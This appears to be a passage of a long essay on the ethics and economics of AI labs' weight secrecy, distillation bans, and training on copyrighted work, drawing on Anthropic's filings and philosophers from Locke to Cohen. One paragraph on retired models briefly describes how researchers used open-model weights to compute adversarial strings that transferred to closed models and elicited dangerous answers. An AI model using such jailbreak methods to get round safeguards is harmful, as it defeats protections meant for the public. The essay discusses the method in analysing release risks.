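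The argument fits in one line. A developer who wants to break even will pay for training only if

(p − c) × q ≥ F

Here p is the price of a million tokens, c is the cost of producing them, q is the number of tokens the developer expects to sell, in millions, and F is the cost of developing the model. Suppose a model costs $2 billion to develop and $5 per million tokens to run, and the lab sells 400 trillion tokens at $15 per million. The lab earns $4 billion above its running costs, which leaves a $2 billion profit after development costs. If it publishes the weights, hosting companies that paid none of the $2 billion could offer the same model at $6. Even if the lab matches that price and keeps every customer, it earns only $400 million above its running costs and loses $1.6 billion.

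### What Anthropic spends and earns

Some of the best public figures come from the registration statement Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and operating expenses of about $17 billion. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, more than half of the expenses, and staff cost $3.15 billion. Excluding pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, Anthropic made a profit of about $1.6 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) adds that its profit margin on that basis rose from −13% in the first quarter to 19% in the second, though the company expects its costs to rise and its losses to continue.

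Anthropic's computing commitments are much larger than its losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts them at roughly $800 billion, and Franzen notes that a single equipment lease requires $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Usage-based sales supply 80% of revenue, and many customers have made no long-term commitment. If another company began hosting a copy of Claude at half the price, many of them could leave quickly while Anthropic still owed the rent. However, some of that computing serves customers, and Anthropic would need less of it if others ran the model, so not all of the $800 billion is a cost of development.

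Anthropic tells investors that copying threatens its business. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the relevant risk factors: competitors that copy or distil Claude could launch products more cheaply, make Anthropic's products less distinctive, and reproduce Claude's abilities without its safety controls. Anthropic also describes its weights as a high-value target for state-sponsored theft and mentions attempts to copy its models by both permitted and unpermitted means. Fraud is the labs' best complaint against the Chinese distillers, but it is only part of the commercial worry, because a rival that paid for access and broke no rules could do the same damage.

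Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of expensive models, and Meta did so for years, so the claim that nobody would train models without exclusivity is too strong. These companies can earn money from hosting, cloud computing or advertising. If the American security agencies are right about distillation, some of these developers also avoided part of the cost of training by distilling other labs' models. A more careful version of the argument is that labs would spend less on the strongest models if they could not keep them exclusive for a while. That period may be short, because a model earns most of its money before a better one replaces it.

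### The same argument protects authors

Lawmakers have used this reasoning to justify copyright for centuries. The US Constitution lets Congress grant authors exclusive rights for a limited time "to promote the Progress of Science and useful Arts". Thomas Macaulay told the House of Commons in 1841 that copyright was "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers". He accepted the tax as long as it was no heavier than necessary.

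The inequality above also applies to a novelist. If she gives up $100,000 of other income to write a book and earns $4 on each copy, she has to sell 25,000 copies to break even. She will not sell that many if a printer can sell the same book for less without paying her. A lab that relies on the incentive argument to protect its weights therefore has to explain why it should be able to train on authors' work despite their exclusivity.

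*Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic has a good-faith belief in its fair use defence but warns investors in its IPO filing that the law on AI training "has not been authoritatively resolved". The warning also covers open-source licences. Some of these let anyone use a programmer's code but require anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the modifications, so the programmer uses exclusivity to keep the code open. Anthropic trains on code from GitHub but does not publish its weights.

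In 1989, the economists William Landes and Richard Posner made a good general argument that the labs can use. Authors borrow from earlier authors, so stronger copyright pays today's writers more but makes tomorrow's books more expensive to write. Past some point, it reduces the number of new works. A lab can argue that a right to forbid training would go past that point, because it would block a very useful new kind of work to give each author a small additional reward. But a distiller can make the same argument against the labs' restrictions on the use of their outputs.

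### Does training reduce authors' income?

A thief who sells access to Claude's stolen weights is selling Claude itself, and could wipe out the income that was supposed to pay for the model. A lab that trains on a novel does not sell the novel, so the novelist's sales may hardly change. A lab can therefore judge both cases by how much income the owner loses and still defend keeping its weights secret. This is the labs' best reply, and it holds up well for most novels.

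The commercial argument defends the labs less well against a newspaper whose readers get their news from a chatbot. The argument depends on lost sales, whether or not the chatbot copied anything. If enough readers leave, nobody will pay a reporter to cover council meetings, and the chatbot will have no reports of them to summarise. A court may well reject the newspaper's claim, but a lab that uses incentives to justify keeping its weights secret should take the newspaper's lost sales seriously.

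### Whether single works matter

Labs also argue that no single work contributes much to a model. In September 2026, Anthropic told the court in a case brought by music publishers that any one piece of training data has a marginal effect. "What matters is having a large and diverse set of materials," it wrote, according to MLex's *Anthropic files reply for judgment against music publishers' US copyright claims* (2026).

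This is very probably true of the bridge article, but it is also true of every other article, and Claude could not exist if all of them were removed. Similarly, one voter almost never decides an election. The small contribution of each work is a reason for a small payment, but does not by itself justify paying nothing.

Labs assess the value of training data differently when they are its source. One of Claude's answers is worth practically nothing to a distiller, but Anthropic complained about 16 million exchanges taken together. If that is fair, it is also fair to consider the combined value of the articles that labs train on.

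### What licences cost

Several AI companies have bought licences, although labs say licensing would be unworkable. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2024 that OpenAI's agreement with News Corp, the newspaper's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. Reuters put Google's deal with Reddit at about $60 million a year. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay the *New York Times* $20–25 million a year. HarperCollins offered some of its nonfiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company, which Bloomberg identified as Microsoft, train on a book for three years. The publisher would receive the same amount.

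City AM's *OpenAI could face more hurdles for IPO than Anthropic* quotes a commentator, Bason, who thinks OpenAI's licensing may be an implicit admission that rights holders deserve compensation. The deals alone don't show this, since a lab may be paying for fresh articles, clean files, permission to show excerpts, or freedom from a lawsuit. The $5,000 HarperCollins offer looks more like a price for training itself, since a copy of the book costs about $30. But it dates from 2024, before Judge Alsup allowed training on bought books, and a buyer who trusts that ruling has much less reason to pay $5,000.

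The table shows what the 482,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost at different prices. It compares those totals with the $16.8 billion that Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $183 million a day.

| Basis | Per book | All 482,000 books | Time Anthropic needs to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bought copy | $30 | $14.5 million | 2 hours |
| The settlement | $3,110 | $1.5 billion | 8 days |
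| HarperCollins rate, three years | $5,000 | $2.4 billion | 13 days |
| Highest award for wilful infringement | $150,000 | $72 billion | 13 months |

A three-year licence for all these books at the HarperCollins rate would cost about $800 million a year, or 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace, which Anthropic could afford. Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell, which are suing Anthropic over songs, allege that it treats the $1.5 billion as "just the cost of doing business", according to Music Business Worldwide. That sum is now a modest cost, equal to eight days of revenue, but it was a much heavier one when Anthropic agreed to pay it, since the company earned only $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025.

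Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* reports that the music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO are seeking far more, over $3 billion for more than 20,000 songs. That is about $150,000 per song, the legal maximum, and is a poor guide to what a licence would cost.

The labs' objection is much stronger for the whole corpus. At the HarperCollins rate, a 100,000-word book costs about 3.75 cents per token, so ten trillion tokens would cost $375 billion, more than five years of Anthropic's revenue at its recent pace. A lab also could not negotiate with the millions of people who own the web's pages, many of whom nobody could find.

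A common fund would avoid the negotiations. American radio stations pay music societies a share of their revenue for the right to play any song in the societies' catalogues. If Anthropic paid 5% of its revenue into a similar fund, it would contribute about $3.4 billion a year. Divided equally among 10 trillion tokens, that is about $45 for a novel and 40 cents for the bridge article. A newspaper with 200,000 articles of that length would get about $80,000 a year, perhaps enough to employ one reporter. It would get more if other labs joined.

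These figures are crude. Dividing the money equally would pay as much for spam as for reporting, and some of the tokens come from users or other AI models, which would need no payment. The fund's managers would also have to know which works a lab had used, and the labs keep that secret. Still, the example weakens the claim that payment is unworkable. Labs could not buy a separate licence for everything on the web, but running a fund is mostly administration.

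### Smaller developers

The Justice Department's worry that only the largest companies could afford to pay applies mainly to fixed prices. A start-up with $1 million in revenue could not pay $5,000 a book for half a million books, but a fee of 5% of its revenue would be $50,000. The cost of computing is probably a bigger barrier to small companies than such a fee would be. One large computing lease costs Anthropic about $25 billion a year, more than seven times what it would pay into the fund.

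Developers that publish their weights and charge nothing would owe the fund nothing, though hosting companies might earn a lot from their models. The fund would probably have to charge the hosts as well, and the hosts would pass some of the cost on to the small companies that use open-weight models because they are cheap.

Concern for small developers cannot excuse a large one from paying. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. Anthropic can reasonably argue that courts should not make fair use depend on the defendant's wealth, but Congress could easily exempt small companies from a fee for training on others' work.

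### What labs do with weights they could spare

Companies rarely state their motives in full, so whether they publish their older and smaller models is useful evidence of why they withhold weights. A lab that withholds weights only for safety should be willing to publish models too weak to be dangerous, while one that wants to protect its sales should be willing to publish models that no longer sell.

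When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it still kept the weights of GPT-3.5 secret, though GPT-3.5 was almost three years old and clearly weaker. Safety cannot easily explain that choice. OpenAI had built gpt-oss for release, so it could decide beforehand which data and methods to expose, but it had not prepared GPT-3.5 this way.

Elon Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok-1 in March 2024 and of Grok 2.5 in August 2025, when it was already selling Grok 4. This fits the incentive argument, in which a company keeps a model exclusive while it earns money and then releases it. But xAI still restricted learning from its work, because the Grok 2.5 licence forbade using the model to train other models, except by adapting Grok itself.

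In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that Meta could afford to publish Llama because its business was not selling access to models. A year later, citing safety, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 Meta launched a new model, Muse Spark, without publishing its weights, though it hoped to publish later versions. By then its models had become both more capable and more expensive, so either safety or commercial motives could explain the change.

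Public statements are weaker evidence than releases. In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes Anthropic as the most prominent holdout. One critic quoted by The Next Web attributed Anthropic's position to open weights competing "with their corporate economic strategy". Amodei denied seeking a ban, for commercial or any other reasons. The critic's point about incentives is reasonable, especially as Constellation Research's *Anthropic* reports that businesses unhappy with high token costs are turning to open models. But Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs those models, and Google and OpenAI joined the appeal while keeping their best weights secret.

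### Retired models

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It did not promise to publish them. Its reasons for preserving them included research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility that models have interests of their own.

Claude 2 is a good test of the commercial argument. It came out in July 2023, and Anthropic stopped offering it two years later. In the inequality, q is now zero, so Anthropic would lose no direct sales by publishing the weights, and hardly anyone would choose Claude 2 over the much better models they can download free. Claude 2 is also not one of the "sufficiently capable" models that Amodei, in a statement by Anthropic, argues against releasing because they could help attackers make pandemic viruses faster than defenders could respond.

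There are still innocent reasons to withhold Claude 2's weights. They would reveal the model's internal structure, which later Claude models may partly share. Anthropic would also have to pay staff to test how an attacker could retrain the model, and the release would bring in no revenue. If Claude 2 has memorized novels or people's private details, publishing the weights would spread those too. Authors may have little sympathy for the copyright concern, since it comes from Anthropic's own use of other people's books, but leaking private details would harm the people they describe.

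An old model's weights could also help attackers get past newer models' safeguards. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of an open model, Vicuna, to calculate strings of characters that made it answer dangerous requests. When they added the same strings to requests for closed models, the strings worked far more often on OpenAI's models than on Claude. The researchers suggested that this was because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If related models share weaknesses, Claude 2's weights might help someone find prompts that work on a later Claude. This risk should shrink as Anthropic changes how it trains its models, so it is a better reason to withhold last year's model than one from 2023.

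Anthropic could publish an old model's weights without ignoring its shareholders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors could therefore accept a small commercial loss if they thought researchers would learn enough from Claude 2. They could also decide the loss was too large, and say so.

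## Principles that could justify both practices

Anthropic would still face the charge of inconsistency if it published Claude 2's weights, because it would still train on other people's work while forbidding customers to train rival models on Claude's answers. To defend both practices, a lab needs one or more principles that it would also accept when they count against it. Philosophers have long debated most of the candidates, usually in relation to land, books or secret recipes.

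### What consistency requires

A consistent lab treats like cases alike. If it treats two cases differently, it has to name a relevant difference and accept what that difference implies in other cases. Suppose Anthropic argues that it may train on the bridge article, but that a customer may not train on Claude's answers because the customer accepted a contract. That difference is real, but if contracts matter, Anthropic must also respect the terms of any newspaper it subscribes to, including a ban on AI training. If it would not, the contract is not its real reason for treating the two cases differently.

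A position can be consistent and still wrong, such as the view that anybody may copy anything, including stolen weights. Inconsistency doesn't show which practice should change, since a lab could resolve it by either paying authors or no longer restricting its customers. A lab may combine several principles, as long as it applies all of them to itself.

Five cases help to tell the principles apart:

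- A lab buys a novel and trains a model on it.
- A lab downloads the same novel from a pirate library and trains on it.
- A company runs a model whose weights someone stole from a lab.
- A customer pays for a model's answers and trains another model on them, although the terms forbid it.
- The public demands that a lab publish its weights.

A lab that defends both practices wants to train on the purchased novel, condemn the company and the customer, and refuse the public's demand. The pirated novel is harder to defend. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion over its pirated books but still defends the training itself. In July 2026 its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, said that the ruling that training on books is fair use "remains the law today" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

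In the table, "allowed" means only that the principle gives no reason against the act. Another principle might.

| Principle | Purchased novel | Pirated novel | Stolen weights | Paid answers, against the terms | Duty to publish weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People may learn from what is published and keep secrets | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | No |
| People may learn from a work but not replace it | Allowed | Wrong | Wrong if the lab loses sales | Wrong for a rival | No |
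| Ideas are free, expression is owned | Allowed | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed | No |
| Labour earns control | Wrong without permission | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| The best total consequences | Probably allowed | Probably wrong | Almost always wrong | Depends on the facts | For some old models |
| Consent | Wrong without permission | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | No |
| Preventing grave harm | Allowed | Allowed | Wrong if the model is dangerous | Wrong if the answers are dangerous | No |

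### Published work and secrets

Under the simplest principle, anyone may learn from published work, but nobody may take what its owner has kept private. Most people accept something like this in private life. For example, a woman selling her house has to disclose damp in the cellar but can keep her diary to herself.

This principle fully justifies keeping weights secret but not banning distillation, because customers may publish Claude's answers. If Anthropic adds that customers promised not to train on those answers, it is relying on consent, a different principle with its own consequences.

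One objection is that owners shouldn't be free to withhold information, because sharing it doesn't deprive them of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intellectual Property* gives a reply from the philosopher Adam Moore, who points out that people can also share medical records, financial details and military secrets without using them up. Nobody concludes that the public has a claim to see them. Similarly, a million people could run Claude at once, which is a reason to want the weights public but doesn't show that anyone has a right to them.

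The harder problem is deciding what counts as published. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) presents evidence that OpenAI trained on O'Reilly Media books that were not publicly accessible, though it reports a small sample and uncertain estimates. If selling a book to anyone who pays makes it public, OpenAI could learn from O'Reilly's books, but the answers Anthropic sells are public too. If a paywall keeps a book private, Claude's answers may also be private, but then OpenAI should not train on O'Reilly's books. A lab that wants to train on paywalled books and protect its paid answers needs to identify some other difference between them.

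### Learning from a work without replacing it

Ross lost its case largely because it used Westlaw's headnotes to compete with Westlaw. The corresponding moral principle is that people may learn from a work but may not use it to make something that takes its owner's customers. Under this principle, a lab may train on a novel it bought, because Claude doesn't replace the novel. It may not pirate the novel, because the pirated copy replaces a sale, whatever the lab does with it afterwards. A rival may not train a general assistant on Claude's answers, but a company may use them to build an invoice sorter.

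Of the seven principles, this one comes closest to what the labs want. It supports the ban on distillation, which the published-or-secret principle does not, and it partly supports secrecy. It rules out stealing Claude's current model and selling access to it, because Anthropic would lose customers. But it gives no reason to object to a historian who obtains Claude 2's leaked weights and studies them at home, because Claude 2 no longer has customers. It also doesn't require Anthropic to give the historian the weights, since it is about using other people's work, not disclosing one's own.

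A lab could therefore hold both principles. It could keep secrets, learn from anything published, and object to anyone who uses its published answers to replace it. I think that is the most defensible version of the labs' position, but a lab that holds it must stop using newspapers' work to replace them, or pay them when it does. It must also give up distilling its competitors' models, which Elon Musk described as general practice among AI companies.

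One objection to this principle is that most honest competition replaces something. An apprentice baker learns the trade from an older one, opens a shop across the street and takes half the customers. Defenders can answer that the apprentice bakes every loaf herself, while a distiller takes millions of finished answers and gets a rival product for a fraction of the original cost. But a novelist can describe the labs in the same way. Judge Alsup thought competition from new books was no more a legal harm than competition from well-taught schoolchildren. A lab that agrees with him about novelists cannot easily complain that MiniMax competes with Claude. If it complains only about how much was copied and how cheaply, it has accepted the reasoning behind Judge Chhabria's market dilution theory.

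### Ideas and expression

Copyright law lets anyone use an author's ideas but not the author's wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Einstein's theory of relativity. Anyone may read Einstein's articles, explain the theory in their own words and own the copyright in that explanation, though hiding the source may be plagiarism.

The moral principle that people may freely take ideas, but not an author's expression, defends training better than it defends anything else the labs do. A lab takes only ideas when its model learns how detective stories work, but it also takes expression when its model can recite nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and to that extent it has done wrong. Pirate libraries copy authors' exact words without permission, and a lab that downloads those copies takes part in the wrong.

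This principle gives weights little protection, since they are closer to a method than to anyone's wording. It also gives little protection against distillation, because no person wrote the wording of Claude's answers and a distiller mostly wants the patterns behind it. A lab that relies on this principle to justify its training therefore needs another one to condemn stealing weights, and will probably have to accept distillation.

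Authors can object that the principle doesn't fit machines. A person can learn an idea from a book without copying a sentence, but a lab has to copy every sentence before training can start. Labs reply that nobody reads these copies, and that a scholar who photocopies a chapter to take notes has not stolen it. That reply is fair if the scholar then throws the photocopy away, but it is less convincing if the model can reproduce the chapter.

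### Labour and control

John Locke argued in 1689 that people own their bodies and therefore their work. Someone who clears and plants a field that nobody owns makes it hers by mixing her labour with it. Locke added a condition, now called the proviso, that she must leave "enough, and as good" for others.

Labs favour the principle that labour earns control when they talk about their own models. Their engineers spent years on the models, they reason, so the company should decide what happens to the weights and the answers. But a novelist also spent years on her book. By the same principle, she decides whether anyone may train on it, even if they have paid $30 for a copy. A lab could adopt a weaker version, in which labour earns only a fair price. The lab could then train on a novel it had bought, but customers who had paid for Claude's answers could train on those too.

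It is also unclear whose labour produced the model. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) asks this about AI outputs and names three candidates: the user, the engineers, and the countless people whose works were in the training data. An example from the Stanford encyclopedia shows why the answer matters. Ginger, a cook, invents a noodle recipe, and Fred may buy it if he promises not to reveal it. The promise has moral weight partly because the recipe is hers. If she had taken it from someone else, it would be unclear whether Fred was bound. Anthropic's ban on training with Claude's answers resembles Ginger's deal with Fred. Anthropic did a great deal of the work, but it got much of the training data from people it never asked.

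The philosopher Edwin Hettinger made a more general version of this objection in 1989. He argued that the skills and tools people use to create things are products of society, so no one creator can claim the full value of the result. Other critics compare such a creator to a worker who lays the last brick of a public dam and then claims the dam. Mossoff (2012), in *Saving Locke from Marx*, replies that Hettinger replaced Locke's theory with a different one, in which physical labour creates economic value in proportion to effort. If Mossoff is right, Anthropic doesn't have to work out what share of Claude's value it created, but neither does the novelist with her book, and her claim over it stands.

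The nineteenth-century writer Pierre-Joseph Proudhon objected that if working on something earns a right to it, the next person to work on it should earn one too. This helps distillers' case, since they also work when they write the prompts, filter the answers and train a new model.

Locke's proviso seems easy for a lab to meet, since training on a novel leaves it available to everyone else. Locke also claimed that someone who makes land productive will "increase the common stock of mankind", as Hull quotes him in *Clearing the Rubbish*, and labs can say the same of a useful model. But *Beyond Public Access* warns that labs that don't pay for what they use may reduce the quality and variety of what people put online. If newspapers close or put everything behind paywalls, the next developer will not find as good a web as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Free Software Magazine's *Corporations trained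 AI on everything they could, so why can't we?* makes the related complaint that the first companies moved fast while the law was unclear, but newcomers now have to comply strictly.

### The best total consequences

A consequentialist judges these practices by their total effects, not by who deserves what. Training on purchased novels is acceptable if the model's benefits outweigh any loss to writing, as they probably do for most novels. Pirating the novels is harder to defend because buying them would have cost so little. Running stolen weights discourages investment and may give a dangerous model to people who would misuse it. Distillation lowers prices for users but also reduces the reward for building the next model, so whether it is acceptable depends on which effect is larger.

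This is the only one of the seven principles that could require a lab to publish weights. By this principle, secrecy is worse than patents, which give inventors up to 20 years of exclusive use in return for disclosure. A similar rule for AI would let a lab keep a model's weights secret while the model earned money, then require the lab to publish them unless the model was dangerous. Anthropic would lose little by publishing Claude 2's weights under such a rule. Some economists have proposed replacing exclusive rights with rewards that a government could pay from taxes once it knew how valuable an invention was.

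The main objection is that nobody has good data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the effect of intellectual property on innovation as an unsettled empirical question, and cites a study based on interviews with 31 chief executives to show how hard good evidence is to get. Each side can therefore choose the estimate that suits it. One partial reply is to prefer policies that do reasonably well on either side's estimates. Buying the books used for training is one such policy, because it costs a large lab almost nothing and removes a real harm.

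Critics also worry that this reasoning would sacrifice a few writers to the convenience of millions of users. It would if the only choices were free training and no training. But a lab could share some of its revenue with writers and still preserve nearly all of the benefit, so the best outcome may well include payment.

### Consent

If using someone's work requires their permission, the labs' protections are justified. A lab doesn't consent to the theft of its weights, its customers agreed not to train on its models' answers, and no one can force it to publish. But few novelists have agreed to let anyone train on their books, so the same principle would make most of the labs' own training wrong.

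Labs could argue that authors consent by publishing. Tosi (2018), in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, explains that silence counts as consent only where people understand it as a sign of agreement. A chairman who asks a meeting for objections and hears none may go ahead, but nobody asked a novelist who published in 1995 about language models. The argument is better for people writing on the web today, who have at least heard of robots.txt, but they face an unattractive choice between being trained on and being hard to find. David Hume made the same point in 1752 about citizens who supposedly consent to a government by not emigrating. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can escape the captain's authority only by jumping into the sea.

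For consent to be meaningful, contributors should also be able to withdraw it. *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data* (2026) describes TRANSFER, a creative archive whose members can remove their work, and notes that nobody can remove work from a model that has been trained on it. A lab that relied on consent would have to tell contributors this before they agreed.

The best objection to requiring consent is that a general requirement would be intolerable, because reviewers would have to ask authors before criticising them and students would have to ask before learning. A defender can limit the requirement to copying whole works by machine, or accept an opt-out instead of advance permission. With an opt-out, a lab could train on the many pages whose owners had not objected. It would have to honour every objection it could find, including one in a website's terms, and it could fairly expect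 distillers to honour its own.

### Preventing grave harm

If a lab withholds weights because attackers could use them to build biological weapons, its reason doesn't depend on owning them. Anyone who had the weights, including a thief, would have the same reason not to publish them. This argument is therefore the firmest support for keeping the strongest models' weights secret. It doesn't justify withholding harmless models or restricting the use of harmless answers, and it has no bearing on whether authors should be paid.

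Critics object that the labs judge the danger of their own models and benefit from a high estimate. Someone outside the labs could judge it instead, as government testers in Britain and the United States already do for some models.

### Fair play

Many critics of the labs would accept most of these verdicts and still complain that the labs have taken a great deal from everyone and given too little back.

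In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this complaint precise, arguing that when people restrict their freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise, they have a right to "a similar submission" from anyone who benefits. John Rawls took up the idea and called it the duty of fair play. Tosi gives the example of a railway with ticket machines but no barriers. A passenger who rides free does wrong even if the train would have run anyway, because the other passengers' fares made the service possible. Tosi lists five conditions for the duty: the scheme has rules, it is reasonably just, it benefits the person, the person accepts the benefit, and the members bear some burden.

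Some sources of training data meet these conditions quite well. Volunteers write Wikipedia under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text, provided they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. Many programmers publish code under similar rules. The bridge article fits less well because the newspaper published it to earn money, not as its share of a common project. The philosopher A. John Simmons doubts that even a modern state is close-knit enough to count as a cooperative enterprise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007), and the web is larger and looser than any state.

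Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people cannot create debts by handing out benefits nobody asked for. He imagined neighbours who set up a public entertainment system and give each resident a day to run it. Nozick thought that a resident who has enjoyed the broadcasts from her window doesn't have to take her turn. Labs might say that the web is like these broadcasts, because anyone can come across what is published there.

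Nozick's resident merely overhears the broadcasts, but labs send crawlers to collect web pages, knowing that other people made them. Simmons distinguishes receiving a benefit from accepting it, and allows that someone can owe something in return if they knowingly accept the products of a cooperative scheme and think them worth the burdens involved. Labs clearly meet that standard. Nozick's resident would be in a similar position if she recorded every broadcast and sold the recordings.

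Ronald Dworkin's example of a street musician is more useful to the labs. A passer-by who stops to listen and pays nothing may be selfish but has broken no obligation, because the musician set no rule that listeners must pay. Similarly, much of what people post on the web, such as recipes and jokes, is a gift they enjoy giving, and readers owe them nothing in return. Reciprocity therefore gives stronger claims to people who published on stated terms than to people who published without any.

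### What kind of return

The Free Software Foundation, which promotes software that users can study and change, wants openness in return for the use of its work. In March 2026 it noted that Anthropic's training data apparently included a book to which it holds the copyright, a biography of its founder, Richard Stallman. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) reports that the book's licence lets anyone use it freely but requires derivative works to stay free. Slashdot's *FSF Threatens Anthropic Over Infringed Copyright* quotes a statement in which the foundation urged Anthropic to give users the complete model along with its training inputs, settings and source code. The foundation said that if it ever joined a lawsuit like the authors', it would ask for "user freedom as compensation" (Boing Boing's *Free Software Foundation demands freedom from Anthropic,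 not money*).

Tosi's account partly supports the foundation. He argues that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme must follow its rules and, like parties to a contract, can't choose to give something else instead. On that view, Anthropic can't meet its obligation by offering a free chatbot. But the foundation's rule applies only to works derived from the book, and the two sides would dispute whether a model is derived from every text it learned from. One biography among trillions of tokens is also a weak reason to publish an entire model.

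Other contributors have other rules, and Anthropic cannot satisfy all of them by publishing its weights. The newspaper wants money or readers. Published weights might hurt it, since any hosting company could then offer a cheap chatbot that answers questions about the bridge. Reddit wants a licence fee, and it wants developers to delete posts that its users delete. That is impossible once thousands of people have downloaded a model trained on those posts. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) similarly criticises developers who present open models as their return to the communities that supplied the data, because such models often remain closed to outside scrutiny and give those communities little credit.

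The case for releasing a model is strongest when the public paid for it, so it is weaker for Claude, which investors and customers funded. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) quotes a member of the National Library of Norway saying that the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government funds it. A researcher at the German institute Fraunhofer IAIS gives the same reason for publishing Teuken-7B, a model that took 800,000 hours of publicly funded computing to train.

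Some writers think the public also has a claim on privately funded models. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that AI trained on public knowledge should be available to everyone, as library books are, not only to people who can pay. A lab could meet much of this demand without publishing anything, by offering a good free service or giving schools and libraries access. Moore rejects the idea that society owns a share of whatever people build from common knowledge. He thinks the same reasoning would give society a share of a student's good grade, since the student also learned from others. He also says people already pay for common knowledge through education, but this point is weaker for a lab, which paid nothing for most of the pages it crawled.

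Labs can also claim that they already give something back. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) grants that AI now produces new material for everyone, including important mathematical results, and suggests comparing AI companies to fertiliser makers, whose product makes others more productive. But it also calls the companies "incomparable defectors" from the information commons. They hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people whose work trained the models are receiving only low billions, mostly from the Anthropic settlement. The fertiliser comparison also omits that AI companies built their product from the work of the people it is supposed to make more productive.

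Hart's phrase "a similar submission" suggests a way for labs to reciprocate that they seldom discuss. They benefit from a rule that anyone may learn from what others publish, even when those others object. To reciprocate, labs would follow the same rule and let people learn from the answers they release. A lab could do this without publishing its weights, but it would have to drop its ban on distillation, at least for customers who pay and give their real names.

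This return does nothing for the newspaper, which has no use for the right to train a model and would rather have a share of the revenue. It also hurts the lab more than offering a free chatbot would, because rivals would use it. A lab could instead pay those who published on condition of payment, credit those who asked for credit, and let others learn from its answers as it learned from theirs. It would then owe open weights only to contributors whose terms clearly asked for them. Even that obligation has limits. Tosi compares fair play with consent, and someone who promises to commit a murder has no duty to do it, or at least has a much stronger duty not to. A lab that owed a community an open model could not meet that obligation by releasing one that helped strangers make a virus, and would have to compensate the community in another way.

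## Whether the asymmetry weakens secrecy justified by safety

Labs' best reason for keeping their strongest weights secret is to prevent grave harm. The asymmetry between what labs take and what they allow hardly affects whether this argument is sound, but it matters a good deal to whether a lab has the standing to complain about others, whether people should believe what it tells them, and whether it should have the power to decide. Critics treat these as one question when they object that companies which train on everyone's work, and forbid others to train on theirs, are in no position to lecture anyone about safety.

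### Whether the argument is sound

Suppose Anthropic warns that someone who trained the safeguards out of Claude Fable 5.2 could use it to make a dangerous virus. Whether the warning is true depends on what the model can do and what attackers lack, not on whether Anthropic pirated the books in its training data or paid their authors.

In Techdirt's *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), Mike Masnick judges the argument separately from the people making it. He agrees with the Justice Department that training is fair use, although he distrusts its motives and OpenAI's. He rejects the brief's national security argument as weak and unnecessary. But he expects judges to doubt even a reasonable filing from the department, because it has lost their trust with bad filings in other cases.

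A judge who distrusts the department can still check its reasoning by reading the precedents it cites. Outsiders can rarely check a lab's claim about a secret model that way, so losing people's trust hurts a lab more than it hurts the department.

Hypocrisy counts against an argument that depends on a principle the arguer rejects. If a lab said that nobody may use a creator's work without permission, its own crawling of the web for training data would show that it did not believe this. The safety argument for secrecy does not depend on such a principle.

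### Whether the lab has standing to complain

Philosophers call a person's entitlement to blame someone else "standing." G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) opens with an Israeli ambassador's condemnation of Palestinian attacks on civilians. Cohen asked who was entitled to condemn such attacks, a separate question from whether they were wrong.

Cohen gave an example from his childhood. Shapiro complains that Goldstein missed last night at the club, and Goldstein answers "Look who's talking", because Shapiro missed two nights the week before. Unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference, he loses his power to condemn Goldstein, even if the complaint is correct. Cohen contrasted this with the retort "You're involved in it yourself". For example, a Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying the officer's own order, though everyone else can.

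MiniMax could try both retorts on Anthropic. "Look who's talking" works against the complaint that distillers get cheaply what others worked hard to make, but not against the complaint about fake accounts, unless Anthropic's crawlers have used comparable deception. MiniMax could also reply that Anthropic refused to sell to Chinese companies and so left them no honest way to buy Claude's answers. But MiniMax could reasonably have trained on something else.

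R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocrites lose the standing to blame others because they violate the equal standing of persons. On his account, people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct just as critically. Hypocrites don't do this, and so treat their own interests as more important than those of the people they blame. *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All* (2024) defends this kind of explanation against recent critics.

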